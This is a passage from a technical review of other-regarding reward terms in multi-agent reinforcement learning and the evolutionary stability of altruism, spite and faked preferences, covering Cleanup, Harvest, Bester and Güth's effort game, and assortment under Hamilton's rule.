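With a fixed weight, an agent's reward rises whenever another agent gains. Inequity aversion depends on the gaps between payoffs instead. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

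reward of agent i = payoff of i − α/(N − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of i) − β/(N − 1) × (total amount by which i is ahead of others).

α measures agent i's aversion to having less than others, and β measures its aversion to having more. An extra unit for another agent raises i's reward by β/(N − 1) while that agent has less than i, and lowers it by α/(N − 1) while that agent has more.

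In the donation game, an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 3 while its partner earns −1, so its reward is 3 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives it 2, so cooperation is stable when β is at least 1/4. This threshold is equivalent to w = 1/3. When an agent is ahead, its reward is (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff, so at β = 1/4 its partner's payoff has one third the weight of its own. Mutual defection is also stable, because cooperating with a defector gives a reward of −1 − 4α, compared with 0 for defecting.

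Inequity aversion turns the donation game into a stag hunt. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, an agent does better by cooperating only if it expects its partner to cooperate at least half the time. A fixed weight above 1/3 on the partner's payoff makes cooperation better whatever the partner does.

In games with many steps, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals:

total now = f × previous total + payoff now,

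where f is a number below 1. If f is 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it and still counts for 0.36 twenty steps later.

These running totals let a small coefficient have a large effect. With f = 0.95, one apple adds 20 to the running totals over time. At β = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone would lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 in penalties for each apple, which equals the reward for the apple (ignoring the discount on later rewards). The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, but such coefficients cannot be read as values of w.

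The two aversions worked in different games. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead raised the group's total return. When all five agents in a group had this aversion, two of them cleaned consistently. An agent that is ahead can effectively reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others and so narrows the gap. Aversion to being behind did not help, since firing at free riders does not in itself make cleaning more attractive.

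In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly. Payoff gaps in this game depend on the changing arrangement of apples and are a poor sign of overharvesting. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and one agent out of five with this aversion was enough. It fired at agents that were taking more than it did, and they learned to hold back. The apples lasted, but the outcome was far from efficient, because each hit lowers the group's total payoff by 51, the value of 51 apples, and these penalties cancelled a large part of what the group gained from its harvest.

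The number of agents that need the term therefore depends on how the term works. One agent can punish four others, but a single agent that dislikes being ahead will fall behind if it cleans the river for a group of free riders. In Cleanup, most of the group had to have this aversion. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a model of large groups, in which the penalty for being ahead makes cooperation worthwhile in the short run only once enough others cooperate. Several early cooperators tend to emerge by chance in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

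Aversion to being behind can also reduce social welfare without producing any cooperation. In a test with two agents in separate rooms, one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples, but it gained nothing by doing so. Agents averse to being behind pressed the button, while selfish agents did not.

### Combining altruism with fairness

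Terms that depend only on relative payoffs give agents no reason to raise everyone's payoff together. For example, one method in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of social dilemma games and algorithms, penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average payoff to its own differs from a target. If the target is equal payoffs, agents with one apple each meet it as well as agents with a hundred each.

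Wei and colleagues combine concern for the level of the partner's payoff with concern for equality. For two agents, their formula is

reward = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on the agent's own return. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ reduce the reward from unequal outcomes. The formula uses future returns rather than running totals of past payoffs, so an agent that has just cleaned gets credit for the apples still to come.

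For Cleanup they chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows the effect on three ways of dividing a total of 20.

| Own return | Partner's return | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 13.2 | 10.2 |

With a weighted sum, the agent would maximize its reward by giving nearly everything away. The lower ρ removes most of that incentive. Even so, when both returns are equal, one more apple for the partner is worth 2.3 times as much to the agent as one for itself. This is well above the limit of w = 1 that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend.

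In a harder version of the task, the cleaning beam failed half the time. The pair trained with the combined formula collected the 0.31 apples per step reported earlier, while an inequity-averse pair collected 0.14. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the combined formula, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned regularly in six of ten runs with the combined formula and three of ten with inequity aversion.

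In the pair trained on a team reward, only one agent cleaned. The pair cleaned almost as often (0.28 cleaning actions per step, compared with 0.30) but collected 42 per cent fewer apples. This suggests that, with two agents and an unreliable beam, how the agents divided the work affected how many apples they collected as well as who got them.

In further tests, the weight on the partner's return mainly determined how much the agents cleaned, while ρ determined how evenly they shared the work and the apples. When the weight on an agent's own return was very small, the agents shared both very unevenly.

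In two-player Harvest, agents trained with the combined formula collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for a team reward, 0.49 for selfish rewards and 0.43 for inequity aversion. The agents trained with the formula kept collecting at a steady rate throughout an episode, whereas the selfish and inequity-averse pairs had almost no apples left at the end. These figures come from one random seed per method, so the order could change with more runs. Wei and colleagues compare their agents with other learners rather than with the best possible total, so their results show an improvement in both games but not how close the agents came to the efficient outcome.

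### Estimating payoffs that agents cannot see

All these methods give each agent the true payoffs of the others. Mohamed and colleagues instead gave each agent only its own payoff during training, along with what the others observe and do. The agent learns from its own experience to predict its payoff, then uses what it learned to estimate the payoffs of the others. For example, an agent that has earned 10 by reaching an open door can estimate what another agent earns there.

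The estimates then replace true payoffs in an ordinary other-regarding term. The researchers tested the estimates in two places, the training reward and the policy update. In the policy update, they change how strongly learning reinforces an action but do not change the reward. The researchers also added a look-ahead to some versions, which estimates what another agent will earn later from its present position.

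They compared these agents with selfish learners and with learners that saw true payoffs. After choosing settings on separate runs, they trained each version eight times. The table gives the average total return per episode, with the lowest-earning agent's return in brackets. The policy update uses the estimated average, and the reward with the look-ahead uses estimated inequity aversion.

| Term added | Escape Room, 5 agents | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
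|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Others' average, true | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Others' average, estimated | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity aversion, true | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity aversion, estimated | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |

Escape Room is the only one of the three games with a known optimum, and several versions reached its total of 17. A low weight, w = 0.05, is enough to keep that outcome stable, because if one of the three agents at the lever leaves, it gains 1 and the two at the door lose 20 between them. But an agent that pulls the lever alone loses 1 and doesn't open the door. Everyone staying idle is therefore stable at every weight, as joint hare hunting is in the stag hunt.

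The version that used the estimated average in the reward without the look-ahead did get stuck there. Its agents earned exactly 0 because they had too little experience of the open door to recognise its value to others. The look-ahead helped because an agent can learn which positions are promising before it sees any payoff from them. At every group size tested, from two to twelve, at least one version with estimated payoffs reached the optimum, but with five agents only three of sixteen versions came within 10 per cent of it.

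In Cleanup, the version with the highest total in the table left one agent with nothing, and its two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Estimated inequity aversion produced about 12 per cent less but divided the apples almost equally. It also did better than inequity aversion with true payoffs, where agents stopped eating if the penalty for being ahead was strong. The researchers think a running total of true payoffs makes a cleaner look far behind even when apples will soon grow for it, while the estimate looks ahead and accounts for those apples. They did not test this explanation separately.

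True payoffs were more useful in Harvest. With the others' true average in the reward, the total was three times that of selfish agents, though one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Inequity aversion with true payoffs led agents to fire at one another, and the resulting losses varied widely between runs. In a control experiment, agents whose own payoff was merely rescaled, with no information about anyone else, collected 302 in total, more than agents with estimated inequity aversion. The 416 collected with the estimated average is a smaller improvement over this control than over the selfish agents' 211.

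Success at one group size did not carry over to others. With nine agents in Harvest, all but one of the main versions with an other-regarding term ended with large negative totals. The settings had looked good in the tuning runs, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that a term is safe to use.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried to make agents take turns at the lever in Escape Room. Each agent kept a record of past returns and gave less weight to its own gains when it had been ahead. With five agents, one version gave every agent a positive average return, but the total return fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents shared the lever without coordinating who would pull it. Exactly three pulled at the first step in about 18 per cent of episodes, the rate that independent choices would produce.

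Limiting what agents could see caused a different failure. When each agent saw only the 15 by 15 cells around itself, the estimated average still worked in Cleanup, but agents using estimated inequity aversion with the look-ahead earned nothing. Their payoff estimates remained accurate, but the look-ahead was inaccurate for positions in unfamiliar parts of the map, so agents responded to inequalities that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true payoffs also destroyed their cooperation.

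The method assumes that everyone values the same events equally. In one test, two of five Cleanup agents earned 2 for each apple while the others earned 1. Social welfare would have been higher if those two had eaten more of the apples, but they ate about as many as the rest. Agents that saw the true payoffs did no better at giving those two a larger share.

### Why a sufficient weight can still fail in training

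Counting others' payoffs makes an agent's reward noisier. Suppose an agent in a group of seven is learning something that affects only its own payoff, such as how to find apples. If the other six agents' payoffs vary independently and as widely as its own, the variance of its reward is 1 + 6w² times that of a selfish agent. At w = 0.4 the variance nearly doubles. At w = 1 it is seven times as high, so the agent needs about seven times as much experience to detect the same improvement.

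A very low weight does not solve the problem, because it also shrinks the reward for cooperating. In the donation game, cooperation raises the reward by 3w − 1, which is 2 at w = 1 but only 0.2 at w = 0.4. When the weight is just above the threshold, the gain is hard for the learning algorithm to detect. The best weight for training depends on which difficulty is greater. In the seven-agent games that Willis and colleagues tested, weights near the threshold gave higher totals than w = 1.

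An agent must put more weight on others' payoffs to cooperate when the benefits to them are delayed. Mohamed and colleagues discount later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an immediate one. If an agent gives up one apple now to clean, and the others gain three apples 100 steps later, the agent needs a weight of 0.91, compared with 0.33 if they gained the apples immediately. With a delay of more than about 110 steps, even w = 1 is not enough.

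Inequity aversion can shorten this delay. An agent that stays among the apples gets ahead of the cleaners at once, so the penalty arrives long before the river becomes too dirty for apples to grow. Hughes and colleagues describe the penalty as an early warning. When they tested this by delaying the penalty, its benefit in Cleanup disappeared. In Harvest, a delayed penalty for being behind no longer led to effective punishment of overharvesting.

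Telling which rewards an agent caused, a problem that also arises with team rewards, gets harder as the number of agents grows, because each agent's actions account for a smaller part of what the others receive. In Escape Room, agents trained with Mohamed and colleagues' estimated-average term earned at least two thirds of the optimum in groups of up to ten, but nothing in a group of twelve. The researchers attribute this to the averaging, which shrinks the effect of each agent's action as the group grows.

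Some algorithms address the problem by using information that independent learners lack. Guo and colleagues include one that evaluates agents' actions with a shared estimate of future reward, and another that expresses the team's expected reward as a sum of individual contributions. Both require a central training process, which may not exist if different organisations build the agents.

A term that helps an agent with one partner can lower its payoff with another. Peysakhovich and Lerer's argument for a single prosocial agent depends on the partner learning to hunt stag in return. Suppose the partner instead hunts stag half the time and hare the other half, whatever the agent does. An agent with w = 1 hunts stag whenever it believes the partner will do so with probability above 0.375, so it hunts stag here and earns 2 on average, whereas hunting hare would have earned it 3. Hunting stag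 lowers the agent's average payoff by 1 but raises the partner's by 2, so welfare rises.

In a social dilemma, a prosocial agent's partner has an incentive not to learn to cooperate, because it earns more by exploiting the agent. Hughes and colleagues found that this incentive made agents averse to being ahead "quite exploitable". Populations with mixed preferences can also behave differently from uniform ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest making cooperation in such games conditional on the partner's behaviour. In the donation game, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a fixed weight above 1/3 lacks this protection, because it keeps cooperating even with a selfish defector.

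## Whether other-regarding rewards survive selection on individual payoff

An agent that keeps cooperating with a selfish defector is at a disadvantage when fitness is the material payoff. To study whether such agents can survive, economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In the older, direct approach, selection acts on actions, so one type always cooperates and another always defects. In the indirect approach, selection acts on preferences, which for a trained agent are the terms in its reward. Each agent takes the best action according to its own reward, and agents with higher material payoffs leave more copies. Preferences change slowly, as reward terms do in population-based training, so economists assume that agents reach an equilibrium before selection changes the mix of preferences.

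### Random matching

Suppose a share p of a large population has w = 0.5 and the rest are selfish. The agents play the donation game in random pairs and cannot see each other's weights. Agents with w = 0.5 cooperate and selfish agents defect. Each agent meets a cooperator with probability p, so cooperators earn 3p − 1 on average and selfish agents earn 3p. When 90 per cent cooperate, for example, cooperators earn 1.7 and selfish agents earn 2.7. Cooperators earn 1 less at every p, so the other-regarding term dies out from any starting share below 100 per cent.

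If each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. Cooperators that start at 99 per cent of the population fall to half of it after 4.6 units and to 1 per cent after 9.2. The average payoff, 2p, falls from 1.98 to 0.02, even though selection favours the higher-scoring type throughout.

A weight of 0.34 reduces an agent's own payoff here as much as a weight of 1, because both make the agent cooperate with everyone. Selection therefore leaves only the terms that are too weak to produce cooperation.

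Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove a more general result for two-player games. When agents cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. At any other outcome, some other action would give a higher material payoff. A newcomer that maximises its own material payoff will take that action, and the others cannot recognise the newcomer and respond to it. Every strict equilibrium, in which a player would lose by changing its action, is also stable. This includes mutual defection in the donation game.

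### When partners can see the weight

The result can change if agents know each other's weights before they act. In the donation game, this knowledge doesn't help an agent with a fixed weight, because a selfish partner earns 1 more by defecting whatever it knows about the agent. Such knowledge can help in games where the partner's best action depends on what the agent will do.

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied such a game. Two agents choose effort levels x and y, and the first agent's material payoff is

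x(ky + m − x).

The constant m is positive, and k measures how much each agent's effort affects the other. If k is positive, more effort by one agent raises the other's payoff. An agent with weight w on its partner's payoff gets the highest reward from

x = (m + k(1 + w)y) / 2.

The agent works harder when its weight is higher and, if k is positive, when its partner works harder. Two agents with the same weight both settle at m/(2 − k(1 + w)). With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the results are:

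| Weight of both agents | Effort of each | Material payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 1 (efficient) | 1 | 0.5 |

A single agent with w = 1/3 in a selfish population chooses an effort of 0.727, and its partner, expecting this, raises its own effort from 0.667 to 0.682. The altruist earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn with each other. Its partner earns even more, 0.465, but few selfish agents have such a partner while altruists are rare, so the altruist's type spreads.

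How far the weight rises depends on how strongly partners respond. If an agent raises its effort by a small amount, its partner gains, and the partner then raises its own effort by k(1 + w)/2 times that amount. When both agents are at the same effort, this response gives back the same fraction of what the partner gained. An agent maximising its material payoff with this response in mind would count the returned part as its own. An agent with weight w ignores the response but counts w times its partner's gain. The two choose the same effort if w equals the returned fraction, so the stable weight satisfies w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives

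w = k / (2 − k).

For k = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton give the same formula in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* and credit it to Alex Possajennikov, who extended Bester and Güth's result. This weight is the only evolutionarily stable one in this game if agents always choose the action that maximizes their reward.

Selection thus favours some altruism, but not enough to reach the efficient outcome. When everyone has w = 1, each agent earns 0.5. If a newcomer has w = 1/3, it chooses 0.8 and its partner chooses 0.9. The newcomer then earns 0.52 and the partner 0.45. Lower weights therefore spread until the population reaches w = 1/3. At that weight, agents close about 44 per cent of the gap between the selfish and the efficient payoff. The shortfall shrinks as k approaches 1, and at k = 0.9 the stable weight is 0.82.

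### Selection for spite

When k is negative, the stable weight is also negative, so agents give up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's. With k = −1 and m = 1, the payoff is x(1 − x − y), the profit of a seller in the Cournot market described earlier, and the stable weight is −1/3.

A seller with this weight produces 0.4 when it faces a selfish rival, and the rival cuts its output to 0.3. The spiteful seller earns 0.12, more than the 0.111 a seller earns in a selfish pair, and the rival earns 0.09. But once all sellers are spiteful, each produces 0.375 and earns only 0.094, so selection on individual profit has left them worse off than if they had all stayed selfish. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 0.667 to 0.75 and the price falls. Total surplus, which includes the buyers' gains, rises from 0.444 to 0.469.

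Whether selection favours a positive or negative weight on the other player's payoff depends on how that player responds, as well as on whether effort helps or harms. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that later work linked the favoured sign to whether one player's effort makes further effort by the other more or less worthwhile. Suppose two farmers share a channel, and each clears less of it when the other clears more. A farmer known to care about the other does more of the work and gets less help. Selection then favours a negative weight, even though clearing the channel benefits both.

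Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that some distortion of an agent's actual payoffs is advantageous in almost every game. Pure selfishness is therefore a special case when preferences are visible, but the advantageous distortion need not be altruistic.

### Hidden and faked preferences

All of this assumes that partners know each other's weights. If the altruist's partner in the Bester and Güth game does not know the altruist's weight, the partner keeps its effort at 0.667 instead of raising it. The altruist still works harder than a selfish agent would, but earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 a selfish agent would earn.

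A small weight can survive selection even if partners see it only some of the time. Suppose the agent knows when they see it. A newcomer with w = 1/3 then needs to be visible in about 63 per cent of its encounters to earn more than the selfish agents around it, but one with w = 0.1 needs only about 19 per cent. This is because a slight change from the selfish effort barely lowers the agent's payoff when no one responds, while the benefit of a response grows in proportion to the change. Lower visibility therefore reduces the weight that selection favours but does not immediately bring it to zero.

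Visible preferences also create an incentive to fake them. In a population where everyone has w = 1/3 and earns 0.469, a selfish agent that passes for one of them leads its partner to choose 0.75. The selfish agent chooses 0.6875 and earns 0.473. If selfish agents can copy the signal without losing payoff, they spread, and the signal no longer shows who is altruistic.

In 1987, the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can benefit its owner because others can partly detect it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reviews the later debate. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argued that successful signals attract imitators, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and imitations. Ed Hopkins proposed that altruistic behaviour can itself be a signal, because it requires sacrifice and brings better partners.

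Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin model preferences evolving together with the ability to deceive others about them. DiGiovanni and colleagues say the stable strategies in that model depend on whether the burden of the extra cognition is large enough relative to its benefits. They assume visible preferences in their own work, arguing that players can learn each other's preferences through repeated interaction, but acknowledge that players often have reason to send false signals.

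### Committing to a fixed action

The Bester and Güth result also assumes that agents always respond to their partner's preferences. The spiteful seller gains only because its selfish rival cuts output in response. If the rival instead commits to producing 1/3, the spiteful seller produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, which is less than the 0.111 each seller earns when both are selfish.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let two kinds of strategy compete. One kind maximises a reward that gives some weight to the partner's payoff. The other takes the same action against everyone, and partners know that action in advance. With both kinds present, no strategy in the Bester and Güth game is evolutionarily stable. Some are neutrally stable, meaning that a rare alternative can do as well as the established strategy but not better. These include the agent with w = k/(2 − k) and the agent that always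 takes the action selfish players would choose in equilibrium.

This weakens the altruists' position. When everyone has w = 1/3 and chooses 0.75, an agent that always chooses 0.75 earns the same as the others, so its share can grow by chance. The altruistic weight was stable because altruists respond to selfish newcomers in a way that lowers the newcomers' payoff to 0.465. Agents fixed at 0.75 don't respond, so selfish newcomers earn 0.473 against them. Once about half the population has switched to the fixed action, a selfish newcomer earns more than the 0.469 that everyone else gets.

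### The secret handshake

A further assumption is that agents differ only in how much weight they give the partner's payoff. Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference and find that a stable outcome must be efficient when preferences are visible. The reason is a strategy Robson described in 1990, which economists call the secret handshake. A newcomer behaves like the established agents when it meets them, but chooses the efficient action with another newcomer.

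In a donation game where the established agents all defect, for example, the newcomers defect against them but cooperate with each other. Suppose each newcomer recognises another with probability q and cooperates only then. Two newcomers that meet earn 3q − q = 2q each on average. If newcomers make up a share e of the population, their average payoff is 2qe, while everyone else earns 0. The advantage is tiny when q and e are small, but positive for any q above zero.

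Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, reach a similar result when players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is unstable if agents have any chance of observing the other player's preferences. Their model assumes that an agent sees either the true preferences or nothing. They cite work by Pardo in which agents can also see false preferences, and strict equilibria such as mutual defection become stable again if the signals are noisy enough.

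The handshake threatens the altruists in the Bester and Güth game as much as it threatens selfish agents. Newcomers could choose 0.75 against agents with w = 1/3 and 1 against each other, earning 0.469 and 0.5. If such newcomers can arise, neither selfishness nor partial altruism is stable when preferences are visible. (Dekel and colleagues' proof covers games with finitely many actions, so this assumes that effort comes in small steps.)

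Efficiency is necessary but not sufficient for stability here. Tu and Juang show that with two populations, an efficient outcome is stable if it is a strict equilibrium. With three or more, newcomers in different populations can sometimes displace such an outcome by deviating together, even though every such joint deviation hurts at least one of them.

### What complex strategies cost

DiGiovanni and colleagues answer the last two objections by subtracting a penalty for complexity from each strategy's fitness. An agent that maximises a reward has to work out the best response to each partner, so its strategy is more complex than that of an agent with a fixed action.

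If agents face only one game and calculating responses lowers their payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy is to always choose the action that selfish players would choose in equilibrium. In the Bester and Güth game, an agent that always chooses an effort of 0.75 gets the same payoff from the game as the altruists but avoids the loss from calculating responses, so it replaces them. An agent that always chooses 0.6875 then earns more against these fixed agents than they earn against each other. The best fixed reply to 0.6875 is about 0.672, and the process continues towards the selfish effort of 0.667.

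The cost of complexity also excludes the secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues give this strategy a higher cost because it must tell partners apart and choose a different action for each kind. Against the established agents, it can at best match their payoff before costs. It gains only when it meets its own kind, which almost never happens while it is rare. In the donation game with perfect recognition, a cost of 0.01 would keep the handshake out until its users made up more than 0.5 per cent of the population. The cost is less effective if newcomers arrive in larger numbers or meet each other more often than they would by chance.

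When an agent plays many games, a fixed action that suits one may not suit another, so the agent must learn and store a separate action for each, whereas a single weight on others' payoffs can guide it in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each separate number a strategy uses. With two games, the penalty applies twice to an agent with two fixed actions but once to an agent that maximises a reward, which also incurs a small penalty for calculating its responses.

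In simulations, populations of ten agents played two versions of the Bester and Güth game over 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. In one set of runs, agents spent half their time in a game where effort had almost no effect on the other player (k = 0.001) and half in a game with a fixed k between −0.9 and 0.9. Altruism evolved when k in the second game was clearly positive, and spite when it was clearly negative. When it was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight agents put on the other player's payoff stayed near zero, and at k = −0.01 the population settled on a single fixed action for both games.

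A game that agents play only occasionally can determine whether altruism or spite evolves. When one game had k = −0.75 and the other k = 0.05, spite evolved even if agents played the harmful game only about a tenth of the time, and playing it more often made little difference. Altruism evolved in the same way when the values were 0.75 and −0.05. When agents split their time equally between games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the evolved weight was positive, perhaps because payoffs are larger in the k = 0.5 game, where selfish agents earn 0.444 compared with 0.16 in the other.

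When the cost per number was high enough, reward-maximising agents took over in every tested mix of k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 games. In mixes with up to 70 per cent harmful games, social welfare was then the highest found for that mix. At 90 per cent, it was close to the lowest because the agents had become spiteful. At intermediate costs, populations often switched between selfish reward-maximisers and agents with fixed actions.

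These simulations show that complexity costs can make other-regarding rewards stable, but they don't show that real costs are high enough to do so. In most runs, the researchers set the cost per number at roughly the lowest value that made reward-maximising agents win almost every time. That value was 0.001 or 0.002, which is less than half a per cent of what selfish agents earn at k = 0.5 but 100 to 200 times the cost of calculating responses. They accept that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops a general method only once, whereas it has to learn separate rules and recognise when they apply again and again. Their answer to the secret handshake is proven for a single game but only conjectured for many games.

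DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the argument could apply to reinforcement learning, where training often penalises complex policies and neural networks may favour simple functions. Agents trained together on many similar tasks might then develop other-regarding preferences without a designer adding them. The researchers did not train any agents to test this. If a designer chooses which agents to copy by material payoff alone, complexity affects fitness only through what the agents can easily learn.

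### Visible restrictions on AI agents

Ao and Wu study a case where people cannot see each other's preferences but can see a commitment. They play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and cooperate if they expect their partner to. Each person chooses between an unrestricted AI and a "moral" AI that cannot defect, then sees which one the other person chose.

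In Ao and Wu's example, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, but this bonus is not part of their material payoff. Without AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population is like them. Below that share, everyone defects and gets 1, so selection favours neither type.

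The moral AI makes cooperation possible once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population. If they make up a third, 60 per cent of them choose the moral AI in equilibrium. The other 40 per cent cooperate with its users and defect on everyone else, while selfish people choose the unrestricted AI and always defect. Users of the moral AI earn 1 on average, other conditional cooperators 1.4 and selfish people 1.8. The average payoff in the population rises from 1 to about 1.59, but selfish people gain the most, so their preferences spread. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, at which point no one uses the moral AI and everyone defects again.

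This decline occurs because selfish people can see that the moral AI prevents its user from defecting, and they still do better by defecting themselves. Imitation is not the cause, since a selfish person can look committed only by choosing the moral AI, which would prevent that person from defecting. In the Bester and Güth game, a selfish partner that sees an altruist works harder because doing so raises its own payoff, but a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to cooperate.

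The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls further when people can see each other's AI more often. If they see it only half the time, conditional cooperators stop using the moral AI when their share falls to a third, and selection against them stops there instead of at one sixth. The share also falls slightly further if the moral AI sometimes fails to prevent defection. With a 10 per cent failure rate, conditional cooperators keep using the moral AI until their share falls to about 15.5 per cent.

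Letting people refuse to play can improve the outcome. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who does not. Selfish people use it too, because it is the only way to get a partner, and both they and conditional cooperators earn 3. But selfish people still earn more than conditional cooperators in some other equilibria, and they do not earn less in any. Refusal can therefore stop the decline of conditional cooperators, but it never makes them increase.

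The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes more disclosure than agents currently provide. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, which requires each agent to describe its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but this description does not certify what the agent cannot do.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Agents could also infer each other's weights from behaviour, but they would have to distinguish concern for others from different motives for the same behaviour, such as a bonus for cleaning.

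Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that observing agents in different groups can separate their concern for others from their own interests. They assume that an agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of the others, so λ/(N − 1) corresponds to w. If the agent moves to a group whose members want different things, concern for others changes its behaviour in a way that its own interests would not. They prove that in N-player games, observing N + 1 agents, each in two sufficiently different groups, is enough to recover every λ exactly. The proof assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium where each favours better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

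The tests used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. The observer received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, and error was scaled so that random guessing would score 1. The best method had an error of 0.024 when the recordings covered four agents in four different groups, compared with 0.352 when the same number of recordings came from one group. Two existing methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

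A second test used a small kitchen game based on Overcooked, in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs to cook and deliver food. The error was 0.008 when the observer saw all three pairs and 0.076 when it saw only one. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimates to train an AI partner with a chosen level of altruism. With estimates from the best method, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. With estimates from an existing method, making the partner more altruistic did not raise the chef's payoff and sometimes lowered it.

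An observer can thus infer an agent's weight without being told it, but only after long observation and only if the agent is not trying to mislead. The method also assumes that an agent gives the same weight to everyone it meets. These assumptions exclude a secret-handshake agent, which treats its own kind differently, and a deceiver, which may act altruistically only while others are watching.

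## Assortment: meeting partners of one's own kind

Cooperators die out under random matching because they meet other cooperators no more often than selfish agents do. With assortment, they meet other cooperators more often.

To define it exactly, Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, use a definition that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. With probability r, an agent meets a partner of its own type. With probability 1 − r, it meets a random member of the population, who may happen to be of the same type. If a share p of the population cooperates, then

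- a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p;
- a selfish agent meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p.

The first probability exceeds the second by r, whatever p is. At r = 0 matching is random, and at r = 1 agents meet only their own type.

In the donation game, meeting a cooperator is worth b. Cooperators therefore earn b(r + (1 − r)p) − c on average, and selfish agents earn b(1 − r)p. Cooperators earn more when

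rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who explained in 1964 how selection can favour genes that make animals help their relatives.

Suppose r = 0.5 and 10 per cent of agents cooperate. Cooperators meet another cooperator 55 per cent of the time and earn 0.65 on average, while selfish agents meet a cooperator 5 per cent of the time and earn 0.15. The cooperators' advantage of 0.5 is the same at every p. If each type again grows at a rate equal to its payoff, cooperators rise from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 18 units of time.

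In small populations, luck can override a difference in payoffs. Cooney and colleagues model a population in which one agent at a time is copied, with better odds if its payoff is higher, and the copy replaces a random agent. Their formula gives cooperators the advantage in the donation game under the same condition, rb > c. With 50 agents, moderately weak selection (a strength of 0.1 in their formula) and r = 0.4, a lone cooperator is about 2.7 times as likely to take over a selfish population as a lone selfish agent is to take over a cooperative one. At r = 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.6.

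### Sources of assortment

Kinship produces assortment when relatives get their types from the same source. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, calculate r for several family arrangements. If each child copies one of its two parents at random, full siblings have r = 1/2 and half-siblings have r = 1/4. In the running example, a tendency to cooperate with siblings therefore spreads if siblings share both parents but dies out if they share only one. If a fraction d of couples separate after the first child and each parent has the next child with someone else, r is 1/2 − d/4, which stays above 1/3 until two thirds of couples separate.

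Siblings who copy their types from strangers have no assortment. If a child copies a parent with probability v and otherwise a random adult, their assortment r is v²/2, so v must be above 0.82 for sibling cooperation to spread. Unrelated agents can also have a high r. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, schools teach different business values, and r equals the probability that a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate.

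Physical closeness likewise creates assortment if offspring settle near their parents, because neighbours then tend to be alike. Agents scattered at random over a grid have an r of zero, even if they always play the same four neighbours.

Agents can also sort themselves by the behaviour they see in others, whatever reward produced it. A selfish agent that cooperates to keep its partners is accepted as easily as one with w = 0.5, so sorting by behaviour can sustain cooperation without favouring the other-regarding term.

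### Two conditions with the same threshold

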